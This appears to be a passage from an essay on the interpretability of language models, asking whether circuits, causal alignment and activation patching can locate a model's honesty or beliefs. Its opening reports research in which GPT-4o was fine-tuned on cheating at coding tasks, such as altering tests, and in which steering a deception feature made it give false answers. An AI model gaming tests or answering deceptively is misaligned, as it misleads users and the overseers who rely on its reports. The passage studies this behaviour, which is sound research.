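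In their own experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating at programming tasks, such as altering the tests meant to check the code. The resulting model scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it was more likely to confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have. One of the features that became more active was a deception feature, which responds to conversations in which one character lies to another. Steering the original GPT-4o with this feature increased the false answers about tools more than steering with all but one other feature. Steering with the toxic persona feature didn't increase them but did make the model invent facts about events after its training data ended, so the two kinds of dishonesty responded to different features.

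The deception feature seems to represent lying, whether by the model or by someone else. Amplifying it made GPT-4o deceive, so the feature can affect a model's honesty. But its activity is a poor sign of dishonesty, because it should also be active when an honest model summarises a story about a con man. Its absence would be no better as a sign of honesty, since a model that flatters out of habit may mislead people without representing what it does as deception.

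Evidence for the value itself would have to cover much more. Friedman and Duede discuss a list of marks of desire that Cappelen and Dever take from the philosopher Tim Schroeder. Someone who desires a thing typically acts in ways they believe will bring it about, thinks it good, and notices information that bears on it. No single mark is essential, but enough of them together make a desire. A model that wanted its users not to be misled should therefore avoid false statements, and also notice when a true sentence in its draft could be misread and fix it. Here too Friedman and Duede want evidence from conduct in many settings, and they add that even perfect access to a model's workings may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

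Examining a model's internals can still show whether a single mechanism lies behind its conduct. Suppose weakening one direction made the model worse in every row of the table without impairing its understanding of stories about liars or its recall of facts. There would then be good reason to think that direction is part of what realizes the model's honesty. If each row depended on a different direction, the model could be just as honest, but no single mechanism would produce its honesty, just as no single player supplies the team spirit in Ryle's cricket side.

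## Whether the evidence can single out one location

Two teams starting from different examples might find different directions that both pass every test for honesty. Each direction would be a good candidate for the place where the model's honesty is. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to interpretability. An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers have set. Explanations cover *what* algorithm the network runs and *where* in the network the algorithm runs, and there may be more than one acceptable answer to either question.

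### Two tests on a tiny network

One common test looks for a circuit, a part of the network that connects its inputs to its outputs. A circuit is perfect if it gives the same answers as the whole network when researchers remove everything else. Another test starts from an algorithm and checks for causal alignment, meaning that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

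The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network with three hidden units can compute it:

$$u = a + b, \qquad v = w = \max(0,\, a + b - 1), \qquad y = u - 2v - 2w.$$

The network answers 1 if $y$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | $u$ | $v$ | $w$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
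| 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

If we remove $w$, the answer in the last row is still $2 - 2 = 0$, and the other rows stay the same, so $u$ and $v$ form a perfect circuit. So do $u$ and $w$, and all three units together.

The algorithm "at least one input is 1, but not both" has the intermediate variables *at least one* and *both*. To test whether $v$ carries *both*, we run the network on 1 and 1, but give $v$ the value it has for 1 and 0. The same swap in the algorithm changes *both* from yes to no while *at least one* stays yes, so the output should become 1. The network gives $y = 2 - 0 - 2 = 0$ and answers 0, so $v$ fails the test. If we swap $v$ and $w$ together, $y$ is 2 and the network correctly answers 1. The pair also passes for every other combination of inputs. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, and they score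 an alignment by the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The network has two places, $v$ and $w$, where it registers that both inputs are 1, and either is enough for the right answers. So there is a fact about where it does this, even though it has three perfect circuits. Similarly, if two partners each carry a house key, the question "Where is the key?" has two true answers. There would be no fact about the location only if rival answers remained equally good even given everything about how the network works. The four-weight memory, considered apart from the layers around it, was like that, because it fitted two different sets of stored facts.

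### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 perfect ones. On average, each circuit's units could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways that fit the activations, for a total of 45,543 readings. They also started from algorithms and looked for ways to map them onto the network. They tested only two, and both had perfect mappings. In total they found 159 perfect minimal mappings, meaning ones that no larger perfect mapping contains.

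Some of the 85 circuits may differ only as $u$ and $v$ differ from $u$ and $w$. Finding two algorithms that both fit is a more serious problem. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first input without the second, or the second without the first", and the two versions have different intermediate steps. If a network aligned perfectly with both, the test could not show which steps the network takes.

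Other small networks gave similar results. Fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced both numbers, but only up to four gates.

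The last result makes sense if part of the problem is a shortage of tests. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are only 16 ways to pair one input with another for a swap. Countless prompts require a language model to use what it learned about the Eiffel Tower, and a wrong mapping could fail on any of them. But the model also has billions of weights, so there are far more candidates to rule out. We can't determine from experiments on XOR whether the additional tests or the additional candidates matter more.

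### Circuits in language models

A standard test for language models uses unfinished sentences like "Ana and Ben went up the tower, and Ben gave a ticket to", which the model should continue with "Ana". Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) found two circuits in GPT-2 that each do this perfectly with every other connection switched off. One has 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they share only 96. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. The search penalised overlap, but 20 searches without the penalty also produced circuits with only 20 connections common to them all.

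Chen and colleagues conclude that both circuits are at work when the model runs normally, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. When they switched off the first circuit, the rest of the model chose the right name 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, although it still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Perhaps the second circuit depends disproportionately on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or perhaps the rest of the model interferes with it. Either way, a circuit that can do the task alone may not do it inside the whole model.

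The number of circuits also depends on how finely researchers divide the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits in five models. Circuits made of whole components, such as feed-forward blocks, were consistent for a given task but looked much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but not consistent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia, a family of models built for research.

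Some circuits may differ because researchers have grouped several tasks under one name. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that circuits for variants of the same task can have little overlap, and suggests that models use different mechanisms for different examples. If so, two different circuits could both be correct, each for a slightly different task.

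### Flipping an answer with a few neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights. This single-author preprint is small, with at most 11 questions per model in the main experiment, but it tests groups of neurons unusually thoroughly.

In one test, Yavuz asked Qwen3-1.7B for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. To answer, the model has to identify the country as France and then identify its capital as Paris. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked only which country the tower is in. The model then answered "France" instead of "Paris". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never changed an answer in this way.

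Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. An answer counted as flipped when the model scored the other answer higher. Between one and eight neurons were usually enough to flip it, and often two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so. Among questions where the full 12 flipped the answer, this happened for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Across the three models, it happened for 4 of the 13 questions where the model was confident and 13 of the 15 where it was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

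Simple addition could produce this pattern. Suppose "Paris" leads "France" by 3 points, and replacing any one neuron's activation reduces the lead by 1. Replacing four neurons is then enough to flip the answer, and the 12 contain three separate groups of four. If the lead is 7 points, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight from the 12 must share at least four. The effects Yavuz measured did add up roughly like this, so the separate groups may only be different ways to overcome a small lead. Similarly, if a committee approves a plan by 7 votes to 5, any two members of the majority could have defeated it by switching sides, but that doesn't mean the decision has many locations.

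In an earlier experiment in the same preprint, the result depended heavily on the kind of intervention. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capitals by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference. The neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question. If a neuron always contributes 2.5 to a sum, setting it to zero removes 2.5, but swapping in its value from another question changes nothing. The model may need that constant, but it carries no information about any particular capital.

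These neurons would have passed several of the usual checks. Setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect, and the effect of zeroing the selected ones carried over to rephrased and new questions. The two kinds of intervention sometimes give similar results. On questions like the ones about the Eiffel Tower, setting neurons to zero and giving them values from another question affected Qwen3-1.7B about equally when Yavuz had selected the neurons by setting them to zero.

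### When other parts take over

Disabling part of a network can also mislead because other parts may compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified attention heads in GPT-2 that move the right name into the answer in sentences like the one about Ana and Ben. When they disabled these heads, others that had been mostly inactive took over. In 2023 Tom McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation, which they called the Hydra effect.

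A researcher who disables part of a model and sees little change may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that part, when other parts have compensated for its loss. Inspector Clouseau's case raises the same problem, because he could have reached his conclusion from a different belief. But a model's capacity for self-repair doesn't change the fact of which heads produced the output before anyone interfered.

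Removing one part at a time can miss a lot, even when there are no backups that activate only when needed. Chen and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 that together completed 86.7 per cent of the sentences correctly with everything else switched off. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy above 99 per cent, while removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent.

### Patches that open a new route

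In activation patching, researchers often swap activations along only one direction, leaving the rest unchanged. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that such a swap can change the network's answer by a route it doesn't normally use.

Suppose a network has a unit $c$ that is 1 when the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and −1 when it is about the Colosseum. A second unit, $s$, is always 0 in ordinary use. The network answers "Paris" if $c + 2s$ is positive and "Rome" if it is negative. A third unit, $d$, is also 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but nothing later in the network depends on it.

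Patching $d$ alone has no effect, because nothing responds to it. Patching $s$ alone replaces 0 with 0. But suppose we patch the direction halfway between them, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The values of $(d, s)$ are $(1, 0)$ for the Eiffel Tower, which scores 0.71 along this direction, and $(-1, 0)$ for the Colosseum, which scores −0.71. To give the Eiffel Tower run the Colosseum's score, we have to subtract 1 from both units:

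$$(1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1), \qquad c + 2s = 1 - 2 = -1.$$

The network now answers "Rome", and the opposite patch changes "Rome" to "Paris". By the usual standard, we have found the direction that encodes the city, even though none of the network's ordinary answers depend on $d$ or $s$.

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a direction a network uses can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a patch that involves some of these is not necessarily misleading. They also argued that their method still predicts and controls what the network does. Both sides have a point about the example, because patching the direction reliably changes the answer, which may be all that an engineer wants, but the network does not store the city there.

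*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mapping can also join two directions that the network uses for unrelated purposes, so the problem can arise without a normally inactive unit. In Pythia-1b, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a mapping under which changing the subject's gender, for example from "man" to "woman", made the model favour a plural verb, as if English verbs agreed with gender. The model represents the subject's gender, and it has a direction that affects whether the next verb is plural, but only the mapping connects them.

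That feature is clearly implausible, but others are more believable. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark had suggested that a model might do the same. Sutter and colleagues found a mapping in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to control the carried one. But removing the two dimensions the mapping used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They acknowledge that self-repair could partly explain why the drop was so small.

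### Can every network run every algorithm?

Causal alignment depends on how researchers match the algorithm's variables to the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under matching interventions even when this doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires each one to have its own block of the network. Researchers often transform the activations first, for example by rotating the space to examine directions instead of single units.

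The test is worthless if the transformation can be as complicated as we like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved under fairly mild assumptions that, with no limit on the transformation, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that does the task. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output. The inputs must also be countable, as texts are, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

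Roughly, the proof works because the activations still determine the input. The transformation can therefore recover the input and calculate the algorithm's variables from it itself, and the results then look as if they had been in the network. When a researcher changes one of these variables, the transformation computes the algorithm's new answer and produces activations that make the network give that answer.

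The theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested some of these. They gave Pythia models random weights and trained flexible transformations to align them with an algorithm for sentences like the one about Ana and Ben. The swaps gave the right output almost 100 per cent of the time. A small network with random weights reached over 80 per cent on a different task. However, the transformations for the sentences failed on names that had not appeared in training.

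Philosophers had a similar dispute about what it takes for an object to run a program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that ordinary physical objects would count as running any simple program if this required only a mapping between their states and the program's. In 1992 John Searle argued that, by a similar standard, the wall behind him would count as running a word processor. Suppose a rock passes through four states as it warms in the sun, while a program alternates between states A and B. If we label the rock's first and third states A and the other two B, the rock would count as having run the program.

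Chalmers replied that an object runs a program only if it would have followed the program in other states too, not only in the states it actually went through. He added that the program's state should divide into components, each corresponding to its own part of the object. A rock does not have this organisation just because we label it.

Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on causal abstraction, treat the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of these triviality arguments, because its mappings also get the results of interventions right. A strict version of Chalmers's requirement about parts might rule out these mappings, since an unlimited transformation can mix all the units in a layer, but it would also exclude cases that look genuine. For example, one network learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched. Researchers found the expected variables, one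 for each pair, after rotating the activations, but could not find them in any groups of single units. It is difficult to state a requirement that allows rotations like this one without allowing every transformation.

### Three ways to respond

One response is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Later layers can easily read a direction, so it is reasonable to expect networks to use directions. Sutter and colleagues found that alignment under linear mappings tracked Pythia's ability during training and was close to perfect only in the fully trained model. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do represent some variables this way.

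Requiring mappings to be linear helps, but it isn't enough to single out one location. The mappings that connected gender with verbs were linear, and so were both readings of the four-weight memory. The gender mappings went slightly beyond rotations because they also stretched two dimensions, and rotations alone worked less well. But Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

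A second response is to require that an explanation work in new cases. Geiger and colleagues note that we rarely want to explain only the behaviour we have already seen. A child who judges pairs of shapes and faces by a general procedure for comparing pairs should also be able to compare arrows, once she can tell up from down. Likewise, changing the weights that supposedly carry the belief about the Eiffel Tower should affect more than one sentence. There is some evidence that this works. Geiger and colleagues cite research by Jing Huang and others in which locating variables with linear methods helped predict whether models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

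But the new cases have to differ enough from the old ones. The mappings for gender and verbs also worked on sentences not used in training, and the neurons in Yavuz's first experiment affected new questions about capitals even though they carried no information specific to any of them.

The third response is to accept several explanations if each is useful. Méloux and colleagues compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Geiger and colleagues are also willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under a very permissive mapping. Whether saying so explains anything depends, in their view, on our purposes.

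This is easier to accept about which algorithm a model uses than about where in the model it runs. The two versions of mechanics agree about where a planet is. If every good explanation of how a model answers "Paris" placed the computation in the same block of weights, we would know where to look even if we couldn't choose between the algorithms.

If good explanations point to different places, we need to know why. If the network holds two copies, as with $v$ and $w$, both places are correct. If one explanation depends on a route that the network never uses, its location is wrong. If the explanations differ only because researchers have allowed different mappings, the answer may depend on which mappings suit the researchers' purpose.

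More evidence will break some ties, perhaps including the one between the two readings of the traveller's beliefs and desires, and researchers can run further interventions on a network. So the fact that several candidates pass today's tests doesn't show that there is no fact about where a belief or value is located. That would require an argument that no further intervention or new case could favour one candidate. The 2025 theorem supports such an argument when any mapping is allowed, but not when the mappings are restricted.
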